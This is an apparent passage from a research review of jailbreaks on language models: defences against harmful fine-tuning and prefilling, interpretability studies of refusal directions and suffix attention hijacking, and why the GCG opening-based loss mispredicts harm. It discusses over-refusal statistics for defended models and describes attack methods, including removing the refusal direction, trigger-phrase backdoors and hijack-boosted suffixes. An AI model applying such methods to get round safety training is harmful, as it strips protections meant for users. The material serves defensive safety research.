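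The constraint has no effect until the model has moved, so a few large early steps could destroy the refusals before it begins to act. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a standard technique called warm-up. They also measured each ingredient separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Harmful answers after fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
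|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Examples of an "obedient" persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers behind a hidden trigger phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Harmless summarisation task | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Harmless database-query task | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

In the trigger-phrase row, the rates are for requests that include the trigger. The full method worked against all three attacks, and on Gemma-7B-IT it cut the rate after training on harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. Reaching 4.6% on Llama took both the constraint and warm-up, since the constraint alone left the rate at 29.1%. On the two harmless tasks, warm-up alone did as well as the full method. This fits the earlier finding that most of the damage from harmless fine-tuning happened in the first ten steps, so a developer worried only about accidental damage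 might get most of the benefit from warm-up alone.

Other settings of β show the trade-off between safety and learning. With a weak constraint at every position (β = 0.1), 86.2% of answers were harmful after training on harmful examples. A strong constraint at every position (β = 2) cut this to 0.5% but also stopped the model learning. Its accuracy on a maths dataset was 2.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 25.5% before and 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Constraining mainly the first five tokens kept most of the accuracy gain, reaching 37.4%.

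Strong control over the first five tokens was thus nearly enough to preserve refusals, as the shallow-alignment account predicts. A version that constrained five later tokens instead would strengthen the case by showing that position matters, not just the number of tokens. Later positions were constrained so weakly that harmful fine-tuning may still have taught the model to continue dangerous answers. The rates above would not reveal this, because they come from plain requests, which the model still mostly refused.

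The constrained loss protects a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's own servers, but someone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Recovery training gave only partial protection against such an attacker. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained Llama answered 55.2% of requests harmfully, compared with 88.9% for the original. It did much better after harmless fine-tuning. Summarisation data raised its rate to 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model with the constrained loss brought no consistent further gain.

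### An explicit decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* puts its defense at the start of the response instead of extending safety training to later tokens. The reasoning is that if a short span near the start settles how an answer goes, a defender can use that span too. The method places an assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse there, ahead of the reply.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on an equal mix of harmless conversations and ones in which an attacker builds up to a harmful request over several turns. In one version, a rule gives the model a reward of 1 if its final decision matches the conversation's known label (harmful or harmless) and it writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, a model could earn the reward on harmful conversations by deciding to refuse and writing nothing.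 In the other version, an automated judge scores the reply, and the model may also choose to redirect the user safely.

Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, Llama's share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the rule and 92.9% with the judge. The best competing defence trained on the same data reached 86.3%. On jailbreaks written by people, the trained Llama models gave safe answers only 58.5% and 71.1% of the time, up from 38.0%.

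The decision step contributed more to safety than the reasoning before it. Removing the decision reduced safety on every test set and made the model less safe than the undefended original on human-written attacks. Removing the assessment reduced safety less. Forcing the decision to "refuse" made even an untrained model, given the same instructions, safe on all 104 held-out attacks. This is the same refusal-opening shortcut that Qi and colleagues found in base models, but at a different position. Forcing the decision to "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had also changed how they wrote the reply.

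The training gave limited protection after the decision. The researchers forced a refusal decision, then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A handful of prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama stayed safe for longer, with a gradual decline, while the trained Qwen3 ended up close to its untrained version as the prefill grew. The researchers say their defence isn't meant to cover attackers who can write into the model's answer. GPT-OSS-120B had the same weakness, mostly resisting prefilled reasoning but giving way once Struppek and colleagues skipped the reasoning stage. The attacks in the tests also didn't adapt to the defended model, so the safety figures may be optimistic.

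### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become safer by refusing more requests of every kind, and *ShallowDefend* measured this. XSTest and XSB are sets of harmless requests that a cautious model may wrongly refuse. MT-Bench scores the quality of multi-turn conversation from 1 to 10.

| | Safe answers to attacks (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | XSB refusals (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 |
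| Trained with rule | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 5.86 |
| Trained with judge | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 |
| Trained with rule | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 7.36 |
| Trained with judge | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 6.96 |

The rule-trained Llama refused 51 of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, compared with 25 for the original, and both versions refused at least half of the requests on XSB. The researchers describe the increase in refusals as modest, but it would be noticeable to anyone using the model for medicine, security work or fiction, where harmless requests often sound alarming.

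Training barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama's average over six of them was 66.3% before training and 66.8% after training with the rule. *ShallowDefend* attributes this stability to the test format. The models completed plain text without the chat markers, which largely bypasses safety training.

The same caution applies to the side effects reported in other studies. After recovery training, Llama 2's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Bach and colleagues found changes of at most 1.2 points on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Both results suggest that deeper training leaves general ability intact. But neither set of tests is designed around harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could do well on both and still refuse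 many more of these requests than it did before the training.

Adding harmless data may not easily fix wrongful refusals. In *ShallowDefend*, raising the share of harmless conversations in training lowered their rate only slightly. Raising the share of harmful conversations made the model more robust to human attackers, but the model also refused many more harmless requests and gave worse answers.

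## Studies of model internals: what happens beneath the opening words

Recovery training cut the success of prefilling attacks far more than that of GCG, which suggests that a GCG suffix does more than make the model begin with agreement. The affirmative objective is based on the idea that the opening causes the harmful answer. But a suffix might also change the model's internal state before the first word, and that change could produce both the opening and the harmful answer, in which case the opening would be partly a symptom. Both accounts can be true of the same attack, and researchers have tried to separate them by reading and altering the model's computation as it runs.

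### Hidden states and how researchers change them

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in its input, and each layer updates these lists. Attention, one part of the layer, gives each earlier token a weight and mixes in information from the tokens with large weights. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention. The hidden state at the last token before the answer determines the probabilities for the answer's first token.

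In a chat model, that last token is part of the marker that opens the model's turn. This marker and the other tokens the software adds after the user's message are called template tokens. An adversarial suffix sits just before them, and it can affect the first word of the answer only through the information they take from it.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information the probe was trained to detect, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing the model's internal computation. Attention knockout removes the connection from one group of tokens to another while the model runs. Patching copies internal values from one run into another. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the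 hidden state to push it in a chosen direction.

### A direction that switches refusal on and off

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used steering on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded hidden states at the template tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and subtracted the averages:

r = mean hidden state on harmful requests − mean hidden state on harmless requests

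"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computed r, the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, at every layer and template position, and kept the version that worked best for each model. Removing the component along r from every hidden state made the models answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

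Arditi and colleagues then tested how one adversarial suffix affected the refusal direction, r, in Qwen 1.8B Chat. Harmful requests produced hidden states that lay strongly along r, and adding a random suffix didn't change that. With the adversarial suffix, the hidden states resembled those for harmless requests, and the attention heads that contributed most to r shifted their weight from the request to the suffix. These changes occurred before the model wrote its opening words. However, the test covered only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what r does and that r might represent something like harm or danger.

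Later work suggests that refusal has more than one component. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal. Steering along them, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

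### Suffixes that help after the opening

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined suffixes on a much larger scale. The researchers ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B-it, each time optimizing a suffix for a single AdvBench request, and tried the resulting suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

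They also combined the suffixes with prefilling. Every answer started with the affirmative opening, and the prompt contained either a GCG suffix or a meaningless one. Prefilling was generally more successful with the GCG suffixes. A suffix that worked only by making the model write the opening should have added nothing, because the opening was already in place. The GCG suffixes therefore raised P(harm | opening) as well as P(opening), although the search rewarded only P(opening).

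Suppose a model with a prefilled opening gives a harmful answer 30% of the time after a meaningless suffix and 60% of the time after an optimised one. If the optimised suffix makes the model write that opening itself with probability 0.8, we would expect 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of answers to be harmful through this route based on the 30% rate, but the actual figure is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The model still has to write the opening for this route to work, but half of the harm depends on some other effect of the suffix.

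To find out how the suffix acts, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention between the suffix and one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking it for the template tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking it for other groups did so only occasionally. That result was partly guaranteed, since the suffix can affect the first word of the answer only through the template tokens. In a more informative test, the researchers repeated the block on the template tokens with the affirmative opening already prefilled, and for most suffixes it still undid more than 60% of the jailbreaks. The suffix's changes at the template tokens therefore kept affecting the answer after the opening was in place. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that the opening was sometimes enough without those changes.

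The researchers also tested the other direction with patching. They paired failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the 300 failed attacks then succeeded. Slightly more succeeded when they also copied the output at the first few tokens of the answer.

They also measured how much of the attention update at the last template token came from the suffix. The contributions of all earlier tokens add to one, so a larger share for the suffix leaves less for the request. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten instructions to agree. The researchers call this hijacking. Across 350 suffixes, those that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.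 The correlation also appeared among attempts that ended in refusal, so it doesn't just reflect which attacks succeeded.

If hijacking causes these successes, strengthening it should raise the success rate and weakening it should lower the rate, and both happened. When the researchers added a reward for hijacking to the search, a suffix's average success rate across requests rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. As a defence, they weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens. On prompts chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, this lowered the rate to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1, and it lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 2.2 points. The researchers tested the defence on existing suffixes, so an attacker who searched against the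 defended model might do better. The knockout and patching experiments used only Gemma2.

### How a prefilled opening keeps its hold

The opening still matters, because prefilling works without any suffix. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* studied how, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short affirmative prefill lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Cutting attention from the early answer tokens back to the prefilled ones raised refusals to 24% and reduced the share of answers with harmful procedural content from 51% to 18%. A control that removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left refusals at 1% and harmful content at 50%. Cutting attention to the prefilled tokens from later in the answer also had almost no effect.

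This is good evidence that the opening itself causes some of the harm, and that it keeps doing so for several tokens after the model starts writing. Most answers still didn't turn into refusals, so this effect isn't the whole mechanism. The cut comes too late to affect the first token the model writes, because the hidden state at the last prefilled token has already set that token's probabilities.

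The same cut had a similar effect on the base model, which had no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% under the control. In this model, at least, the prefill seems to work mostly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, the autoregressive commitment described earlier. After the cut, the tuned model often refused, while the base model gave worse answers, so safety training seems to affect mainly what the model does when that tendency is disrupted.

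### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model could comply with a harmful request because it fails to recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and doesn't act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's message with the one at the last token of the chat template that follows it, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. At the end of the message, the states for harmful requests that the models answered mostly resembled those for harmful requests they refused. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests the models answered. The first state seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the second mainly whether the model will refuse.

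Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should lead to different replies. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, where the correct reply is "No", steering along the harm direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally kept it at "No". These different effects suggest that the two directions are distinct.

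Adversarial suffixes and handwritten templates generally lowered the refusal signal but sometimes left the harm signal strong. Persuasive rewording could lower the harm signal too. Fine-tuning on up to 400 harmful examples taught the models to comply but barely changed the harm signal.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found something similar under prefilling. In four small models, a probe at the end of the prompt gave average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 for requests the models answered harmfully, about the same as for those they refused. A prefill can't change what the model has already computed from the prompt, so this similarity is not very surprising. A test with a weaker prefill was more informative. The model still refused 41 of 70 prompts, and the harm score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance. The harm signal therefore seems to affect whether the model refuses, but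 a strong opening can outweigh it.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested whether a harm signal that is missing at the prompt appears during the answer. They measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three attacks that don't rely on suffixes. At the prompt, a persona attack lowered only the refusal signal, an attack that reworded requests lowered only the harm signal, and hiding the request in code lowered both. In the first 32 tokens of the harmful answers, the harm signal was strong for the persona and rewording attacks and weaker for the code attack. The rewording attack therefore lowered the harm signal at the prompt, but the signal still appeared during the answer.

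Chua and colleagues' defence trains the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both at the prompt and in the answer. It cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 15.7% and 25.7% but, unlike the new method, made both models refuse many more harmless requests. The code attack still succeeded against the new method 29.0% of the time on Llama and 34.0% on Qwen, probably because there was little harm signal to connect to a refusal. Someone with the weights could undo the defence with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against it.

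### Harm signals late in an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* tracks the harm signal much further into an answer. It tests whether inserting a second assistant marker partway through makes models refuse. It also trains linear probes on the hidden states at these markers, using harmful and harmless conversations sampled every 25 tokens up to 500 tokens into the answer.

In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer. As the answer went on, they became steadily easier to separate at the inserted markers. At the last token of the answer itself, they became harder to separate. Across several model families, the marker probes were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations.

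Some increase with length is expected, because a longer harmful answer contains more evidence of harm. The increase still contradicts the idea that a model complies because it has lost track of what it is writing. On models such as DeepSeek's, the inserted marker produced fewer refusals, but the probe still identified nearly all the harmful answers, so the information was available even when the model didn't act on it. The weak signal at ordinary answer tokens seems to conflict with Chua and colleagues, who found a harm signal there, but they averaged over 32 tokens and found the direction differently.

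The researchers built two defences on these findings. The first periodically copies the unfinished answer, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the defence stops the original answer. The second uses a probe to read the hidden state at the marker and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. The table shows refusal rates for Gemma-2-9b-it after a prefill of 500 harmful tokens, and the range across four sets of requests.

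| Defence | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3 |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3 |
| Inserted marker, model continues | 79.2–93.6 |
| Inserted marker, probe | 99.7–100 |

The probe also reduced the average success of GCG and three other prompt attacks on this model from over 50% to 2%. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. On Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states outsiders can't read, the version without a probe restored the refusal rate to over 95% after prefills of up to 500 tokens.

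Recovery training was fragile in the same tests. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still detected more than 99% of such cases after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. This supports the finding by Zhao and colleagues that fine-tuning removes refusal more easily than recognition of harm.

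These results count an attack as a failure if the defence triggers at any check, so some harmful text can reach the user before that happens. The defence works only where an operator controls the software around the model.

### Interventions that change more than one thing

An intervention rarely changes only what the researcher intended. Attention weights at each position add up to one, so removing some of them increases the others. Suppose a template token gives 60% of its attention to the suffix, 20% to the request and 20% to everything else. Knocking out its attention to the suffix raises the request's share to 50%. If the model then refuses, the cause might be the loss of what the suffix added or the much greater weight on the request. Both explanations fit the hijacking account, but the knockout can't separate them.

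In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests brought refusals back to 100%, but so did replacing it with the average state for harmless requests. Any large enough disturbance overcame the effect of the prefill, so the return to 100% doesn't show that the harm signal had been restored. Adding only the harm direction to the answer positions had a smaller but more believable effect, raising refusals to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

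Refusal can also hide what a model is able to do. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed some of its models' weights and found that the altered models sometimes refused nearly every request that mentioned harmful content, even requests only to identify the harm. The researchers had to prefill the answers to find out whether the models could still identify it.

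A probe's readings depend on the examples used to train it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the probe gave AdvBench requests an average harm score of 0.97 but gave differently worded harmful requests only 0.49. Even a correct reading doesn't ensure a safe answer. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of skipping layers to save computation, found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at an intermediate layer and still led to harmful answers.

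The detailed evidence on suffixes comes mostly from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and the evidence on prefills mostly from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The finding that models represent harm and refusal separately has more support, including tests by Chua and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Outsiders can run only behavioural tests on closed models, such as the inserted marker on Claude Sonnet 4. These tests can show that a model is still able to refuse, but not which internal signal produced the refusal.

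## Tests of whether a compliant opening predicts a harmful answer

The GCG search ranks candidate suffixes by the affirmative loss, which scores only the opening, and keeps those with the lowest loss. Several groups have checked whether this ranking matches the harmfulness of the full answers, and they found two kinds of failure. In some attacks the average loss is low but the model still refuses from its first word. In others the model writes the whole opening, then gives an answer that is useless to the attacker. A better search can fix only the first problem.

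### A low average loss with an unlikely first word

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, kept the candidate suffixes that GCG discards. They plotted the loss of each candidate for one randomly chosen request to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes with a lower loss succeeded more often, but some failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded. Across 30 requests to Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20%, while 77% had at least one candidate that succeeded.

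That comparison is between one attempt and many thousands, so some of the gain would appear even if the loss predicted harmful answers well. The gain was also smaller on a harder test set, where the rate rose from 1% to 16%. The same kind of search had already failed on just over half the requests in that set.

In their second, more informative experiment, they took suffixes that had a low loss but failed, fed the target opening to the model one token at a time, and recorded how highly the model ranked each target token. The first target token ranked much lower than the later ones, which were at or near the top, so the model began with a word such as "Sorry" and carried on refusing.

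Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, describe the same problem as "token shift" and point out that the loss is an average over the target's tokens. Suppose the target has ten tokens, and a suffix gives the first a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, given the tokens before it. Then

mean loss = (−log 0.05 − 9 × log 0.99) / 10 ≈ 0.31

P(opening) = 0.05 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.046

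A mean loss of 0.31 looks respectable, but the model would write this opening in fewer than one answer in twenty.

A second suffix that gave every token a probability of about 0.73 would have the same mean loss and the same 4.6% chance of producing the exact phrase, but in practice it would be a much better attack. If the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in Liao and Sun's tests, the second suffix produces the whole opening and the first produces none of it. With random sampling, the second suffix still makes the model start with "Sure" 73% of the time, and many of those answers would agree to help in slightly different words.

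Averaging also makes targets of different lengths hard to compare. A mean loss of 0.31 means a probability of about 40% for a three-token opening and 0.2% for a twenty-token one. The total loss is easier to interpret. If it is below 0.69, the whole opening has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens then does too, so a model that always picks the most probable token will write the opening. For a ten-token target, a total below 0.69 means a mean below about 0.07.

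Zhou and colleagues also sampled suffixes during a GCG run and measured how often each one worked. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, whether they scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases or the HarmBench judge. This is weaker evidence than Liao and Sun's token ranks, because even when two measures are closely related, the best of 50 candidates on one will often not be the best on the other. The mismatch also doesn't show that the first token was the cause, because suffixes that produced the opening and then a useless answer would look the same on the plot.

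Liao and Sun gave the first tokens more weight in the loss, but this didn't eliminate the failures. Zhou and colleagues combine a similar weighting with a penalty on refusal phrases. The wording of the target may also cause some of the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 often starts an answer with "Here" but rarely with "Sure". When they dropped "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses, but its success rate stayed about the same or rose only slightly.

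### Exposure bias

Liao and Sun attribute the first-token failure to exposure bias, an old concern about how developers train language models. The standard method, teacher forcing, has the model predict each token from the correct earlier tokens of the training text, even if it would have written something else. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) explains that this follows from the chain rule when the aim is to make the training text as probable as possible. When the model later generates text, it has only its own tokens to build on, so an early mistake becomes part of the context and can lead to more mistakes.

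Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models continue human-written openings instead of their own. If exposure bias were severe, this should have made the continuations much better. They found that the models' own openings did lead to worse continuations, but the loss was limited and didn't seem to grow as the text went on. Later work defined the problem as an accumulation of errors, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that models trained with teacher forcing do accumulate them.

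Jailbreaks are similar in that attackers compute the affirmative loss by teacher forcing. The loss includes the probability of "here" after "Sure", even if the model would almost never write "Sure". But the attack doesn't train the model, and the product of the token probabilities is the exact probability of the opening. This failure requires only that the model keep refusing once it has begun to refuse, so autoregressive commitment helps the defender here. The explanation therefore holds whichever side is right about exposure bias in ordinary text.

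### Openings followed by harmless answers

Zhu and colleagues studied the other failure by running GCG with the standard opening on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They used 50 highly harmful AdvBench requests and labelled all 800 resulting answers by hand. An answer counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three groups:

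- direct refusals
- incomplete answers, in which the model restates the request and then stops or declines
- unfaithful answers, which change the subject or treat the request as a joke or a game

In one unfaithful answer to a request about a bomb, the model took "plant" in the gardening sense and gave watering advice.

About 90% of the attempts failed on each model. Zhu and colleagues then grouped the attempts by final loss. Low-loss suffixes got fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and more than 80% still failed. Exposure bias can't explain these cases, because the model had written the opening itself.

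They also prefilled the standard opening, which brings the loss to zero without any search. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. For these models, the probability of a harmful answer after this opening was low.

The next table shows what happened when Zhu and colleagues gave the search more freedom. In the "suffix" rows, GCG added tokens to the request. In the "whole prompt" rows, it wrote a prompt of the same number of tokens without including the request. An automated judge, which agreed with the hand labels 91.8% of the time, scored these runs.

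| Share of attempts (%) | Harmful answer | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, suffix | 26.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, whole prompt | 42.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, suffix | 16.4 | 37.3 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, whole prompt | 14.1 | 16.2 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, suffix | 16.5 | 48.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole prompt | 47.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 39.0 |
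| Gemma 2 9B, suffix | 9.5 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, whole prompt | 7.4 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 81.9 |

Writing the whole prompt removed most refusals. On Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, many of those refusals became harmful answers, but on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 the success rate fell slightly. Some of the unfaithful answers probably come from the set-up, because the prompt doesn't include the request and the model can only tell what the subject is from its own opening.

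Lengthening the suffix gave a similar result. The success rate doubled on Llama 2, from 13.0% to 26.1%, but stayed between 9.5% and 16.8% on the other three models. A stronger search helped on Llama 2 because the first-token failure was the main obstacle there. It could add little on Gemma 2, which rarely refused directly.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer models may have had deeper safety training, perhaps on the standard opening itself, so that they correct themselves after writing it. This is a conjecture, because Zhu and colleagues had no access to the training data. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) also reports that models often repeat the affirmative opening and then refuse.

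*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model completed the answer harmlessly, "almost mocking the attacker". This single case doesn't show how often that happens. On the same model, GCG with the affirmative objective still succeeded on 63% of 200 HarmBench requests, according to HarmBench's own judge.

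### Judges that mistake the opening for success

Zhu and colleagues used their hand labels to test three common judges, from HarmBench, JailbreakBench (another set of standard jailbreak tests) and StrongREJECT. On Gemma 2, about 10% of the answers were harmful by those labels, but the judges' estimates reached nearly 40%. The judges never labeled a direct refusal a success. They erred on incomplete and unfaithful answers, which are what a model usually produces when it writes the opening without following through. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers built these judges on older models' answers, most of which were plainly harmful or plainly refusals.

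The HarmBench judge matched the hand labels on 93.5% of Llama 2's answers but only 76.0% of Gemma 2's. StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three, though Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off score to fit the same 800 answers. The labels also reflect one team's strict idea of a useful harmful answer, and a judge meant to flag any willingness to help would reasonably count more of these answers as safety failures.

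Checking for refusal phrases leads to similar mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give examples that this test counts as successes, in which the model repeats the target sentence several times, agrees and then changes the subject, or refuses only after the stretch of text that the test checks. The test can also count a harmful answer as a failure because it ends with a legal warning, or because the target sentence contains a word on the list, such as "illegally". In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% when measured by refusal phrases and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o.

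With judges that partly reward the opening itself, loss and success can look closely related even if the model rarely delivers anything harmful.

### Comparing the opening with a refusal

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared the target loss of adversarial prompts for Vicuna-13B with whether each prompt worked. Prompts with a high loss usually failed. Those with a low loss had mixed results, and many with a loss below 0.3 failed. The paper proposed a different predictor, ReGap, that also takes into account the harmless answer the model would otherwise give.

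Write r for that harmless answer, h for the harmful target and x for the prompt with its suffix. Then

ReGap = log [P(r | x) / P_base(r | x)] − log [P(h | x) / P_base(h | x)]

Each term, which Xie and colleagues call the implicit reward, measures how much more likely an answer is under the aligned model than under the base model. The difference between the terms is the quantity k in the DPO loss, which training is meant to raise. A positive ReGap means that the model still favours the harmless answer more than its base model does, and a negative one means that the suffix has reversed this preference.

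Suppose two suffixes both give the harmful opening a probability of 0.4, so both have an affirmative loss of 0.92. The model gives a refusal a probability of 0.5 under the first suffix and 0.02 under the second. If the base model gives the refusal 0.1 and the harmful opening 0.5 in both cases, ReGap is about 1.8 for the first suffix and −1.4 for the second. A search that used only the affirmative loss would rank the second no higher than the first.

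Xie and colleagues compared the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. A predictor no better than chance scores 0.5. ReGap scored 0.97 and the target loss 0.82, so the loss does help predict success, but less well than ReGap. Nearly every prompt with a ReGap below zero worked.

The default success test was keyword matching for refusals. ReGap includes the probability of the harmless answer, which is usually a refusal, so it has a built-in advantage at predicting refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether ReGap would identify the incomplete and mocking answers in Zhu and colleagues' data. Zero isn't a universal threshold either. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ReGap stayed positive for every attacked prompt, although the attack succeeded on 4.8% of the test requests with one try each.

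Xie and colleagues also checked ReGap on models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model answer harmfully. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with other models' triggers and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. This confirms that ReGap responds to a known vulnerability, but the test was easy. The harmful answers came from the same model with its trigger present, so they were bound to be likely when the trigger appeared again.

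### Consistent objectives

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers call this general problem an inconsistent loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They weakened thirteen published defences that had seemed robust, and identified the consistency of the loss as an issue in five. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can fail even when the optimiser finds the best possible value.

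An all-powerful optimiser would remove the first-token failure but not the second failure. An opening with a total loss of zero is certain to appear, but the loss doesn't measure anything after the opening's last token. Prefilling is the closest researchers can get to such an optimiser, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it still produced mostly harmless answers. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the affirmative objective is inconsistent.

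The loss can still be useful to attackers even though it predicts harmful answers inconsistently. In Liao and Sun's plot, a lower loss went with a higher chance of success, and GCG has broken many models by minimising it. The inconsistency is more dangerous when a developer uses a failed attack as evidence of safety. Geisler and colleagues warn that a low success rate under this objective can make a model seem far more robust than it is, and they propose optimising attacks to make the model's own sampled answers harmful.

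### The higher success rates of prefilling studies

Zhu and colleagues' prefilling result seems to conflict with studies in which prefilling often worked. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 42% to 57% of requests, and Struppek and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for the best strategy on several recent models. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the openings and in how each study counted successes.

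Qi and colleagues probably found higher rates because their openings came from real harmful answers, whereas a model can write the standard opening and then stop. A lenient judge is an unlikely explanation, because their scoring was strict too. Later tests by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the choice of opening matters. Using the same four models and the same strict judge, they found other openings that led to harmful answers far more often than the standard one.

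Struppek and colleagues' rates above 90% reflect several attempts per request and the best kind of opening for each model. Their openings that named the request, as the standard one does, averaged 47.1% with five variants each. Five independent attempts would reach that figure if each succeeded only 12% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, so the true rate per attempt is somewhat higher, but it may be close to what Zhu and colleagues saw.

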